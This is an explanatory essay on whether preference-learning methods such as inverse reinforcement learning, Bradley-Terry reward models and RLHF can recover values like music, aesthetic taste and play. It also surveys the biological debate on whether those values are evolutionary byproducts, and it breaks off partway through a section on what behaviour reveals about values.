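# Can preference learning recover human values that serve no function?

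## How preference learning works, and what it means for a value to serve no function

Preference learning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from their behaviour or choices, so that engineers can train or steer AI systems accordingly. A household robot might learn from a person who shows it how to carry a cup, and a chatbot learns from people who pick the better of two replies. Engineers turned to these methods because people can rarely write down what they want precisely enough for a computer to optimise it. The methods may, however, give music, aesthetic taste and play less weight than people do. Some biologists regard these as byproducts of evolution, traits that came along with something useful and have no function of their own. If preference learning does underweight them, the cause may be their lack of function, or it may be something that accompanies that lack, such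 as people disagreeing about these values or seldom revealing them.

A woman plays the piano for an hour most evenings. She lives alone, has no teacher or upcoming recital, and keeps the windows shut. She plays badly, repeats the same few bars many times, and gets to bed later than she should. A system that tries to infer what she wants from her behavior could explain it in several ways. She may love music, be preparing for a performance the system hasn't seen, or be putting off the washing-up. She may also be making a mistake, because she would really rather sleep. Which explanation the system favors depends a good deal on what its engineers assumed people can want and how error-prone they assumed people are.

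### From actions to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fits her case. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A reward function gives each situation or action a number, higher for better, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for the policy that collects the most reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents early algorithms for this, which assume that the behaviour is optimal. One use Ng and Russell had in mind was finding the reward that "a natural system" is optimising, a category that includes pianists.

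The engineer describes the world as a set of states and actions, records what the person does, and chooses a family of candidate rewards. An algorithm then searches that family for rewards under which the recorded actions score higher than the alternatives. The choice of family limits which values the algorithm can recover. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) treats the reward as a weighted sum of features that the engineer has listed in advance. The algorithm sets the weights but cannot add features. If the list for the pianist's evenings contains only hours slept, money earned and dishes washed, no setting of the weights can represent the pianist's love of Schubert.

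Optimal behaviour is too much to ask of someone who hits wrong notes, and researchers usually assume noisy rationality instead, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that, in the simplest case, comes to this:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C

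Here C is the set of options open to the person, c is the option she picks, and r(c) is the reward of the course of events it leads to. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The coefficient β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows without limit her behaviour becomes optimal (*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Jeon and colleagues also include a "grounding function", which translates a choice, such as a spoken instruction or a push on a robot's arm, into the robot behaviour it stands for. This function isn't needed when the options are already courses of behaviour.

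Suppose the pianist chooses between piano and bed each evening, and plays on three evenings out of four. If the gap is how much more reward the piano brings than bed, then under the formula exp(β × gap) equals 3, so β × gap is about 1.1. An engineer who sets β at 1 concludes that the gap is 1.1. One who thinks she is more reliable and sets β at 2 concludes that it is 0.55. With more options and more evenings, the learner uses Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward, multiplies this by the probability of her choices under that reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Even so, a whole set of rewards fits any given behaviour, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes for both optimal and noisily rational agents.

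The formula also describes beginners poorly. When someone is still finding out what she likes, trying Schubert for a month and then Bartók, her choices become steadier with time, but a fixed β assumes they stay equally unreliable. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration, and adds a separate assumption that the person's own estimate of the reward gets closer to the true reward as she goes on.

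### From choices to a score

Chatbot developers mostly work from comparisons. It is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes, and the same goes for tunes. So a company shows a rater two outputs for one prompt and records which the rater prefers. (Language models now do much of this judging too, though according to Lambert the leading laboratories still guard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.) Engineers then train a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it puts out a single number for each prompt and answer. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance of preferring output A to output B to the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

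P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If answer A scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, with 2 points it is 88%, and with 3 points it is 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. The training penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), which is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large when it ranks them in the wrong order. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

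The Bradley-Terry formula is the noisy-rationality model with two options and β set to 1. Jeon and colleagues build their paper on this connection. In a comparison, a person chooses between two options that everyone can see, whereas in a demonstration she implicitly chooses from everything she could have done. Nobody has to list the options in an implicit set, but the engineer may get the set wrong, for example by assuming that the pianist could have gone to a concert she could not afford.

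They illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which a rug lies near the way to a goal. The reward has three weights: one for avoiding the rug, one for not getting it dirty, and one for reaching the goal. A demonstrated path around the rug rules out rewards on which the goal is bad or the rug is a good place to walk. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal teaches the learner only about the rug. Choices reveal only preferences about what differs between the options, so a rater who never sees a pair that differs in beauty reveals nothing about beauty. If somebody in the grid world took a longer path to look out of a window, none of the three weights could express that preference.

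In matters of taste, only somebody's preference settles which answer is better. Lambert, for example, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One has the goldfish chase sunlight round its bowl, and the other has it forget each lap and find the next one new. Neither poem is correct in the way that an answer to "Who is the president?" can be. Some early projects let raters say on an eight-point scale how much they preferred one answer, but reduced this to a win or loss for training. A rater who loved a poem and a rater who only slightly preferred it therefore produced the same training label. The Bradley-Terry model can reflect strength of feeling only through how often people choose one thing over another. It also assumes that a single number captures preferences and that they are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C). *Structure from Strategic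 Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason to look at alternatives.

### From a score to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Engineers train a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Left to itself, this last step would push the model towards whatever odd text happens to earn a high score, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

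maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the model at the start of that training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different. Here β is the weight of the penalty, not the rationality coefficient, which is also written β. A large β keeps the model close to π_ref.

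The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Both terms are averages over answers from π, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, that of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Up to a term that π cannot affect, this is the divergence between π and the distribution one gets by multiplying π_ref by exp(r/β) and rescaling. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are equal, and so the best π is

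π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, runs this formula in reverse to train a language model on the pairs with no separate reward model.

What the trained model writes therefore depends on its starting habits as well as on the reward. For example, before training, a model might answer nine in ten requests for a poem with something conventional and one in ten with something strange. If the reward model scores the strange poem 1 point higher, training with β = 1 raises the strange poem's share from 10% to 23%. With β = 0.5 the share rises to 45%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. By the same arithmetic, when β is small, a reward model that scores strange poems slightly too low can make them almost disappear from the outputs. Even if the reward model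 scores strange poems fairly, the chatbot may seldom write one because it seldom did before training.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert places it beside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. RLHF deals largely with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If training on feedback gives people's taste any influence over a chatbot, most of that influence has to come from this stage.

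### Adaptations, byproducts and exaptations

The claim that music has no function uses "function" in a technical sense. *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) defines an adaptation as a feature that promotes fitness (survival and reproduction) and that natural selection built for the role it now plays. Its function is what it does in that role. A byproduct is a trait that exists because it came along with an adaptation, without being selected for itself.

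Biologists also call byproducts spandrels, after an architectural comparison in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979). The great dome of St Mark's in Venice stands on round arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel, which is unavoidable when a dome is mounted on round arches. Each of the four spandrels has a mosaic with an evangelist at the top and, in the narrow part below, a man pouring water from a pitcher to represent a biblical river. The design fits the triangle so well that a visitor might think the space was made for it. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists regularly made this mistake about organisms, by treating a trait's present use as the explanation of its origin.

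Byproducts can acquire uses. Gould and Vrba coined the word "exaptation" for a feature that now promotes fitness, although natural selection did not shape it for its present role. They call what such a feature does an "effect" rather than a "function". Their example from Darwin is the unfused joints in the skulls of young mammals. These joints help the head through the birth canal and may be indispensable there, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have them too. An exaptation can also begin as an adaptation for something else. In a scenario that Gould and Vrba use without claiming it is true, feathers first kept an animal warm, later helped it catch insects, and later still helped it fly. The black heron of Africa now also uses its wings to shade shallow water so that it can see fish better.

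The term "byproduct" thus describes a trait's origin and leaves open whether the trait is useful now. Gould insisted on this in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997), which applies "spandrel" to anything that arose as a byproduct, even if it later became useful, and counts several key features of the human mind as examples. Other biologists have used "adaptation" more loosely, for any feature that now helps its bearer survive and reproduce. In that sense, singing would be an adaptation if it helps people survive and reproduce today, however it began. A byproduct value is something people care about for its own sake that arose, or is alleged to have arisen, as a byproduct of evolution. Biologists dispute whether music, taste and play are byproducts.

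### Three senses of "serves no function"

Outside biology, people who call an activity functionless often mean something else. They may mean that it has no personal use, so it does not help the person get anything else she wants. When the subject is an AI system, they may mean that it has no task use, so it does not help with the system's assigned job. An activity can lack either kind of use without lacking an evolutionary function, and vice versa.

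The woman at the piano gets nothing from playing beyond the playing itself. A hired pianist at a wedding may play the same sonata for the fee, so the piece has personal use for him, though the evolutionary history of music is the same for both. Reading shows the difference between personal use and evolutionary function more clearly. Writing is about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a capacity for reading, yet reading serves almost every goal in modern life. A taste for sugar, by contrast, plausibly helped our ancestors find energy but is a nuisance to anyone on a diet.

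Task use varies from one request to the next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reprints part of the instructions given to its raters. They were to look for outputs that are helpful, truthful and harmless, and "helpful" meant following the user's intention and helping the user solve their task. The instructions mention a request for a story about a wise frog, where charm is part of the task. Charm is padding in a reply about a broken spreadsheet formula, so a rater who marks it down there has followed the instructions correctly, even if the rater personally likes it. We can therefore learn something about task use from chatbots' dry replies about spreadsheets, but very little about byproducts.

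### What would count as underweighting

A method underweights a value when it gives that value less influence on the learned reward, or on the trained model's outputs, than the people concerned give it themselves. A low weight is accurate if those people also give the value little weight. If the learned reward implies that the pianist would give up ten minutes of sleep for an hour at the keyboard, and she would actually give up forty, the method has greatly underweighted her music. If she would give up only ten, the method is correct. Underweighting should be judged by comparing one value with another in this way, because the engineer can add any constant to all the scores, which makes a poem's raw score meaningless.

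Showing that preference learning underweights a value therefore requires measuring how much people weight it without relying on the method under test. The measure can come from trade-offs people state or make, or from choices the experimenter held back from training. The errors must also be mostly in one direction. A reward model that overrates as many poems as it underrates is inaccurate about poetry but not biased against it. For a trained model, the comparison is between its output and what the same people would pick from the full range of options, because, as the strange poem showed, something can be scored fairly and still not get a fair share of the output.

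To show that a value is recovered poorly because it serves no function, an experimenter would have to compare a byproduct value with one that has a clear evolutionary function. The two would have to match in how often they come up, how much people agree about them and what raters were told to look for, and the byproduct value would still have to be recovered less well.

### How a bias could arise

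None of the algorithms takes such a difference, or the evolutionary history of what people like, as a direct input. IRL takes in states, actions, a list of features and an assumption about how people err. A reward model takes in prompts, pairs of answers and raters' picks. RLHF adds the starting model and the weight of the penalty.

In RLHF the reward comes from raters, so a useless stanza scores higher if a rater prefers it. Lambert quotes a passage from the reinforcement learning literature that likens a system's rewards to those that evolution hard-wired into animals "due to their relevance to reproductive success", but that comparison concerns where animals get their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, discuss a scheme that would use evolution directly. Researchers might reinterpret people's apparent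 mistakes as sensible behaviour in an ancestral environment, and use this to guide their assumptions about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call this extremely difficult in practice and add that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution, "which is certainly not the case". A system built this way could well treat a value that serves no function, such as the enjoyment of Schubert, as an error.

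For the methods in actual use, a bias against byproduct values would have to work through something that tends to go with them, and there are four main candidates:

- **Missing features:** the engineer's list, or the reward model's internal representation, may contain nothing that corresponds to the value.
- **Rare occasions:** people may seldom act on the value where anyone records it, or seldom face a choice in which it makes the difference.
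- **Disagreement between people:** if half the raters prefer one poem and half the other, the Bradley-Terry scores come out equal, however strongly each half feels.
- **What raters are asked:** instructions to reward help with a task may lead raters to set aside tastes that they would act on at home.

Any of these can also affect a value with an undisputed evolutionary function. Parents' love for their children is as strong a candidate for an adaptation as any in human psychology, but it also goes unrecorded when people ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

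## Biological evidence on whether music, beauty and play are byproducts

Songs and games leave few physical traces, so biologists have to use the present behavior of people and other animals to infer whether music, the sense of beauty and play are byproducts. Explanations inferred this way are easy to invent and hard to rule out, and much of the dispute is about what should count as evidence.

### Telling a byproduct from an adaptation

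Gould and Lewontin objected that biologists had made adaptive explanations almost impossible to refute. One of their examples is an experiment by David Barash, who placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser degree, their own mates the first time, but showed little aggression the last time. Barash concluded that males guard their paternity while it is at risk. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might just have recognised the same dummy, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to a male for the first time after laying. When other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers guessed that replacement mates were scarcer in this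 species, which would make attacking a mate unwise, and counted both results as consistent with evolutionary theory.

Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, replied that claims about byproducts can be just as loose as claims about adaptations. Gould had listed religion, reading, the fine arts, commerce and war as side effects of a large brain without explaining how the brain produced them. Buss and colleagues held that an adaptation must be inherited and develop reliably, but it need not be present at birth (babies cannot walk) or still be useful. Their evidence for an adaptation is special design, which means that a trait solves a particular problem so efficiently, precisely and reliably that it is unlikely to be a side effect or the result of chance. Each further feature that fits the problem makes those explanations less likely.

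A byproduct needs no design of its own because it comes with an adaptation. The calcium that makes bones strong also makes them white, and the umbilical cord that feeds a fetus leaves a navel. Buss and colleagues require any claim that a trait is a byproduct to identify the adaptation and explain why the trait comes with it. If the byproduct later became useful, the claim must also identify whether natural selection put it to that use or people did so for their own reasons, as when they play tennis with a hand that evolved for gripping.

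These tests are hard to apply to the mind. To show that a trait is well designed for a problem, a biologist has to know what the problem was, and for most mental traits that is a guess. It is also unclear what counts as a single trait, since hearing a melody, keeping time, wanting to sing and being moved by a song may each have a different history. When evidence is thin, the conclusion depends on which side has the burden of proof. Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a productive evolutionary understanding of music*, take "byproduct" as the default, since most traits of any species are byproducts. Their examples include cycling, which many people enjoy but which, like reading, is too recent to be an adaptation. This default is sensible, but being unable to test the alternatives is not evidence for it.

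### Music as cheesecake

The best-known byproduct account of music comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who suspected in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that music is "auditory cheesecake". People evolved to like the sugar and fat in cheesecake, but did not evolve a taste for cheesecake itself. Music, similarly, would please several mental faculties that evolved for other reasons. These include language, sensitivity to emotional cries, and auditory scene analysis, which is the ability to sort a jumble of sound into its sources, such as a voice and a stream. Why these adaptations should lead to scales, steady beats and choirs remains largely unexplained.

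Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, set out six lines of evidence against this view:

- Complex song has evolved separately in birds, marine mammals, primates and insects, so natural selection can produce something like music.
- Music appears throughout a representative sample of human societies.
- It has an intricate structure, in some ways like grammar.
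- Newborns respond to rhythm and melody.
- Parts of the brain respond selectively to music, and some people are tone-deaf.
- Flutes are at least 40,000 years old, and the human voice and ear are far older.

Mehr and colleagues grant that no single item of evidence is enough. Some items do little to distinguish an adaptation from a byproduct even in combination. The whiteness of bones is universal and ancient, but it is a byproduct. Reading is not an adaptation, yet practised readers have a patch of cortex that responds selectively to written words, and a stroke can take away someone's reading while leaving their speech intact. The evidence from newborns is harder to explain away because they have had little time to learn. Even so, they have spent months listening in the womb, and newborns prepared to hear the melody of speech would respond to tunes as well.

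Pitch perception is probably the best candidate for a trait that natural selection tuned for music. Most people recognise a tune when it starts on a different note, and most other animals do not. People with congenital amusia, a lifelong form of tone-deafness, have trouble with fine differences in pitch but can separate sources of sound normally. Savage, Loui and colleagues, in *Toward inclusive theories of the evolution of musicality*, infer that pitch perception first evolved to separate sources of sound, that singers then used it, and that later selection may have refined it for singing in groups. Speech could also explain the refinement, since a child has to copy the intonation of adults whose voices are much deeper.

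### Courtship, bonding and signalling

Darwin thought that neither enjoying music nor making it was "of the least use to man in reference to his daily habits". He proposed that our ancestors sang to charm the opposite sex, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller revived the idea around 2000, arguing that a good performance advertises a good mate. One difficulty for this theory is that people of both sexes and all ages make music, including at funerals and to babies. Savage and colleagues reply that sexual selection does not require a difference between the sexes. They also cite ethnographic records compiled by Mehr's group, in which 1,152 songs had only male singers and 751 had only female singers, though they attribute such gaps mostly to customs that keep women from performing.

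Mosing and colleagues (2015), in *Did sexual selection shape human music?*, tested the theory that music evolved to attract mates, using data on nearly 11,000 Swedish twins. If the theory is right, musical people should have more sexual partners, start having sex earlier or have more children. Most of these associations were absent or the opposite of what the theory predicts. Modern Sweden, with contraception and recorded music, is a poor model of the distant past, but this is about as direct a test as the theory has had, and the results count against it.

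In *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021) separate music, a cultural product, from musicality, the biological capacities behind it. They think musicality evolved because it creates and strengthens ties between people. Steady beats and distinct pitches make a performance predictable, which lets people join in. Predicting correctly is rewarding, and people come to associate the good feeling with the others taking part. In their scenario, some group first invented calling or stamping in time, which made its members readier to help one another. Those who took to it most easily gained allies and raised more children. Their descendants could then invent more elaborate music, and the cycle continued. Dairy farming is a precedent, since people kept herds before genes for digesting milk in adulthood became common. On this account, musicality began as a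 byproduct and later became an adaptation.

Experiments support the social effect. Students who sang together in time later gave more money to a common pot than students who sang out of time or not at all, and four-year-olds who had made music together were more helpful afterwards. These results concern what music does now and do not establish its origin. Fritz (2021) objected that the bonding hypothesis is so broad that it will be hard to prove or falsify. It can explain courtship, lullabies and war songs, because all of them bring people closer together.

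Mehr and colleagues propose more narrowly that music evolved as a credible signal, one that listeners can trust because it is hard to fake. They identify two situations in which such a signal would have been useful. A group that sings and dances in close coordination shows rivals and possible allies that its members have practised together and can cooperate. A parent who sings to a baby shows that the baby has their attention, since it is difficult to sing and hold a conversation at the same time. Mehr and colleagues also argue against the bonding hypothesis, on the grounds that if group living is already beneficial, there is no reason for a special mechanism to evolve to relieve its stresses, and that language is a better means of coordination. Savage and colleagues reply that once a species lives in groups, anything that further reduces the disadvantages of doing so is still beneficial.

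The journal published 60 commentaries with the two articles. Pinker's accepted the case against bonding but also criticized the alternative, that music evolved for displays between groups and for infant care. If that were so, war songs and lullabies should be especially widespread, yet in Mehr's own cross-cultural survey they were no more widespread than eighteen other kinds of song. Pinker and others also doubted that music, which usually isn't aggressive, could have come from territorial displays, which they took to be aggressive. Mehr and colleagues replied that the survey had not compared how universal the different kinds of song were, and that territorial signals serve to avoid fights. Savage's group asked why singing has a steady beat, which makes it easy for outsiders to join in, if it is meant to impress them.

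The psychologist Valerie van Mulukom objects in her commentary that both articles neglect people who sing or play an instrument alone at home. Savage and colleagues answer that solitary musicians are often practising for company or remembering it. That explains many cases, but it covers a pianist who plays unheard, with no recital to prepare for, only if the music reminds her of someone. Savage and colleagues do allow that some parts of musicality may have nonsocial uses, such as managing one's own mood.

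Savage and colleagues counted only three commentaries that accepted Mehr's case against bonding, and six that favoured a version of Pinker's view or found the evidence too weak to reject it. Many treated bonding and signalling as complementary. The division is real, although the count comes from one of the parties. Harrison and Seale (2021), in *Against unitary theories of music evolution*, concluded that both articles make a good case for some adaptive influence but dismiss byproducts too quickly. Mehr's group concedes more to Pinker than its first article suggests. It accepts that culture can use a musical faculty to produce songs that don't help anyone reproduce, just as an artificial sweetener satisfies a taste that evolved to find calories.

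### Foragers, and people whom music leaves cold

Field studies among foragers can at least show whether people sing when a theory predicts they should. Chittar, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts*, analysed observations of five BaYaka women searching and digging for wild tubers in the Republic of the Congo. The women sang in 316 of 1,704 bouts of digging. If song signals a willingness to cooperate, women should sing most in large groups of people they do not know well, and they did. In the fitted model, an increase of one standard deviation in group size multiplied the odds of singing by about 1.4 when a woman's companions were one standard deviation less familiar than average, and by about 0.7 when they were one standard deviation more familiar.

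The result fits the social bonding theory equally well, since strangers are people one has yet to bond with. Chittar and colleagues describe singing as an icebreaker, and mention that it might also be rehearsal or a way to keep a scattered party together. The women were also much more likely to sing the longer they carried a baby. Being carried already gives a baby some evidence of its mother's attention, so this singing looks at least as much like part of a routine of touch and song as like a signal of attention. Another prediction was that large groups would sing more when far from the village, to keep dangerous animals away. This prediction failed, but hunters may have left few such animals in the area.

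Despite that failure, Jordania (2026), in *Three evolutionary functions of human music*, proposes that our ancestors kept singing when they came down from the trees, and that loud, dissonant, synchronised noise frightened off predators, drove them from their kills and prepared fighters for battle. Jordania draws on animal displays and the clashing harmonies of isolated mountain regions, but reports no new test. Earlier, Clark, Downey and Warren (2014), in *Brain disorders and the biological role of music*, listed two dozen accounts of music's role and added their own, that music let people rehearse risky social situations with little at stake. This resembles the pattern Gould and Lewontin criticised, in which biologists replace one failed adaptive explanation with another.

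Singh and Hill (2025), in *Loss of dance and infant-directed song among the Northern Aché*, drew on decades of fieldwork with a people of Paraguay who lived by hunting and gathering until the 1970s. The Northern Aché sing, but the researchers never saw them dance, or sing to babies, whom they soothe with playful talk and funny faces. Singh and Hill think the Aché once had both practices and lost them. If so, people have to learn lullabies from others, rather than developing them the way they develop walking. The Aché could still have an inherited disposition to respond to lullabies, so this is better evidence about the behaviour than about any disposition underlying it.

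Some people enjoy food, money and company but get no pleasure from music, a condition called musical anhedonia. *Dissociation between Musical and Monetary Reward Responses in Musical Anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero et al., 2014) compared three groups of ten people, who reported high, average or low pleasure from music. The low group could tell which emotion a piece expressed, but their heart rate and skin did not respond to pleasant music as the others' did. They responded normally when playing for money. A later brain-imaging study by some of the same researchers found that the reward system in such people had normal activity during gambling but was less active than other people's during music. Its activity was also less coordinated with that of the auditory cortex.

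Brain imaging suggests that musical pleasure uses the same reward system as food and money, rather than a separate one built by natural selection. People vary in how well their hearing connects to that system. Musical pleasure could depend on this connection whether it is a byproduct or an adaptation.

In *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, Bignardi and colleagues (2025) studied 9,169 Swedish twins and attributed up to 54% of the differences in musical enjoyment to genetic differences. About 70% of that genetic influence was independent of music perception ability and general sensitivity to reward, so musical enjoyment is partly distinct from both. Heritability cannot show what function, if any, the enjoyment serves, because it measures differences between people, and natural selection tends to remove genetic differences in traits that matter a great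 deal to survival or reproduction. Having two eyes, for example, is an adaptation with almost no heritable variation.

### Beauty

Biologists have studied the sense of beauty mostly through mate choice. One school holds that animals find signs of a good mate beautiful. On this view, a peacock must be healthy to grow a splendid train, so a peahen who likes splendid trains gets healthier chicks. Buss and colleagues list preferences for symmetrical faces and certain landscapes among the discoveries of adaptationist thinking. But the link between looks and health is weaker than the theory requires. Cai and colleagues (2019), for example, found no evidence that young women with attractive faces were less prone to infectious illness.

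In *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017), the ornithologist Richard Prum argues that much of what animals find attractive indicates nothing about a mate's quality. He relies on a process that the statistician Ronald Fisher described a century ago. If some females happen to prefer long tails, their offspring tend to inherit both the father's genes for a long tail and the mother's genes for preferring one. The two sets of genes come to occur together, so females who choose long-tailed mates also spread the preference. Tails can then get longer and the preference stronger, even if tail length doesn't indicate health. Prum wants biologists to assume that this process explains an ornament until someone shows that the ornament carries information. In this account, the ornament is an adaptation for attracting mates, but the preference is close to a byproduct because it spreads mainly by being inherited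 along with the ornament.

The data somewhat favour Prum's view, despite the usual objection that choosing a mate takes time and attracts predators, so natural selection should gradually remove a preference that brings no benefit. Prokop and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of many species and found that attractive fathers tend to have attractive sons, but found much weaker evidence that the offspring are better in other respects.

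A preference can also be older than the trait it favours. Male túngara frogs, which Michael Ryan has studied in Panama, add short "chucks" to a whining call, and females prefer calls that include them. Females of a related species, whose own males never make chucks, also prefer calls to which an experimenter has added them. The most likely explanation is that the females' hearing already favoured such sounds and túngara males evolved calls that exploit this bias. Such biases may be widespread. In *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, James and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two calls of the same species, and people tended to pick the one that the animals prefer. If so, part of what we find pleasant to hear comes from how ears and brains process sound, regardless of how we use it.

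None of this explains very well why anyone looks at a still life. Brielmann and Dayan (2022), in *A computational model of aesthetic value*, start from perception instead of mating. They suppose that the brain keeps a model of what it is likely to see and hear, and that aesthetic value has two sources. Leaving out a constant, it comes to

A = w_r · r + w_V · ΔV

Here r is how easily the person processes a stimulus, which Brielmann and Dayan measure by how probable the stimulus is under the person's current model. ΔV is how much the encounter improves that model, measured by how far the model moves towards the range of things the person expects to meet in the long run. The weights w_r and w_V differ between people.

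A nursery rhyme that someone has heard a thousand times scores high on r but has no ΔV left. A first hearing of Bartók may do the reverse, or score low on both if it is too strange for the listener to learn from. A few hard bars that are just beginning to make sense do reasonably well on each, which might be why a pianist repeats them so often. In simulations, the model reproduces known effects of familiarity, complexity and symmetry on people's ratings. These results test the psychology and don't settle how aesthetic pleasure evolved, but the model does suggest that its function is to keep perception working well. It doesn't give a liking for Bartók its own function, because that liking depends on what the listener has already heard. An art form could also be a byproduct of this system, as cheesecake is of our taste for food, if it gives the pleasure of learning without teaching anything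 that was ever useful.

### Play

Gordon Burghardt's *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005) defines play as behaviour that is not fully functional in the context where it occurs. The animal does it for its own sake, repeatedly, and when it is safe and fed, and the behaviour differs from its serious version. Whether play brings a benefit later is an open question. The main proposals are that it trains skills, builds relationships, or teaches the animal about its surroundings and its own abilities.

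Play can be dangerous. In *Survivorship costs of play in the South American fur seal*, Harcourt (1991) saw sea lions kill 26 fur seal pups, 22 of which had been playing, though pups spent only a small part of their time playing. Natural selection should remove such a habit unless its benefits outweigh the danger. There is some evidence that play has benefits. Robert and Johanna Fagen followed brown bear cubs in Alaska and found that those that played more in their first summer were more likely to survive, even after allowing for differences in the cubs' condition. Rats that grow up without playmates deal badly with other rats as adults. Children deliberately make games harder, which would make sense if they were learning from them.

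The most intuitive explanation of play, that it is practice for later skills, has done poorly in direct tests. In *Play fighting does not affect subsequent fighting success in wild meerkats*, Sharpe (2005) found that young meerkats who play-fought more did not win more fights later. Sharpe also found, in related work, that play did not make groups more cohesive. Kittens who had objects to play with were no better at catching prey than kittens who had none. These studies cannot exclude a benefit that needs only a little play, since even the least playful meerkat plays a little.

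Some play may have no benefit and merely repeat movements that are useful elsewhere. A kitten pounces on a leaf because small moving things trigger its hunting movements. *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* (Allison et al., 2020) tested whether juggling pebbles trains captive otters to extract food. Frequent jugglers were no better at food puzzles, and the otters juggled more when they were hungry. Burghardt thinks play began similarly, as surplus activity in animals with spare energy and little to do, and that natural selection later gave some kinds a function. If he is right, the bears and rats would be evidence for that later stage, and the otters' juggling may be an example of the earlier one.

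### How well the label fits

The view that music is a byproduct is only a reasonable working hypothesis. Much of the capacity for music borrows from hearing, speech and movement, though natural selection may have refined a few parts, such as the sense of pitch, for singing. The pleasure of music is the most uncertain part, because it runs on a general reward system and nobody has shown why. Particular tastes can be called byproducts with confidence. Pinker and Mehr's group agree that culture can shape songs far beyond anything natural selection favoured, and no current theory gives the love of Schubert a function of its own.

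The byproduct label fits beauty as a whole less well. The response to faces and bodies very probably evolved through mate choice, even if Prum is right that many of the tastes involved are arbitrary. The more general pleasure in looking and listening may reward improvements in perception, though so far this is a promising model rather than a finding about evolution. Tastes in painting or poetry, which people agree on much less than they do on faces, look most like a byproduct.

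Play is the least likely of the three to be a byproduct. Its disadvantages for young mammals, together with the survival of the bear cubs and the problems of the isolated rats, make it likely that the disposition to play and the enjoyment of it are adaptations in many species, including ours. The specific benefits are far from clear. Particular pastimes, such as chess or juggling pebbles, are byproducts, and so may be much of what adults do for fun once they have learned what they can from play.

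## Theory of what behaviour can reveal about values

A system that watches a pianist has only her behaviour as evidence of what she values, whatever the evolutionary history of her taste for Schubert. More observation is of limited help, because even complete knowledge of what a person does, and would do in any situation, would not determine what she wants.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

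Behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how she goes about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann write this as p(R) = π, where R is her reward function, π is her policy, and p is the planner that turns R into π. The planner includes forgetfulness, bad habits and poor foresight. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and only has to split it into p and R.

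Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy in question. That planner produces the pianist's evenings whether R stands for love of Schubert, hatred of Schubert or love of stamps, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. This matters for an assistant's regret, which is the reward it loses by not following the best policy. They cite a result showing that whatever an assistant does without knowing the true reward, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst possible.

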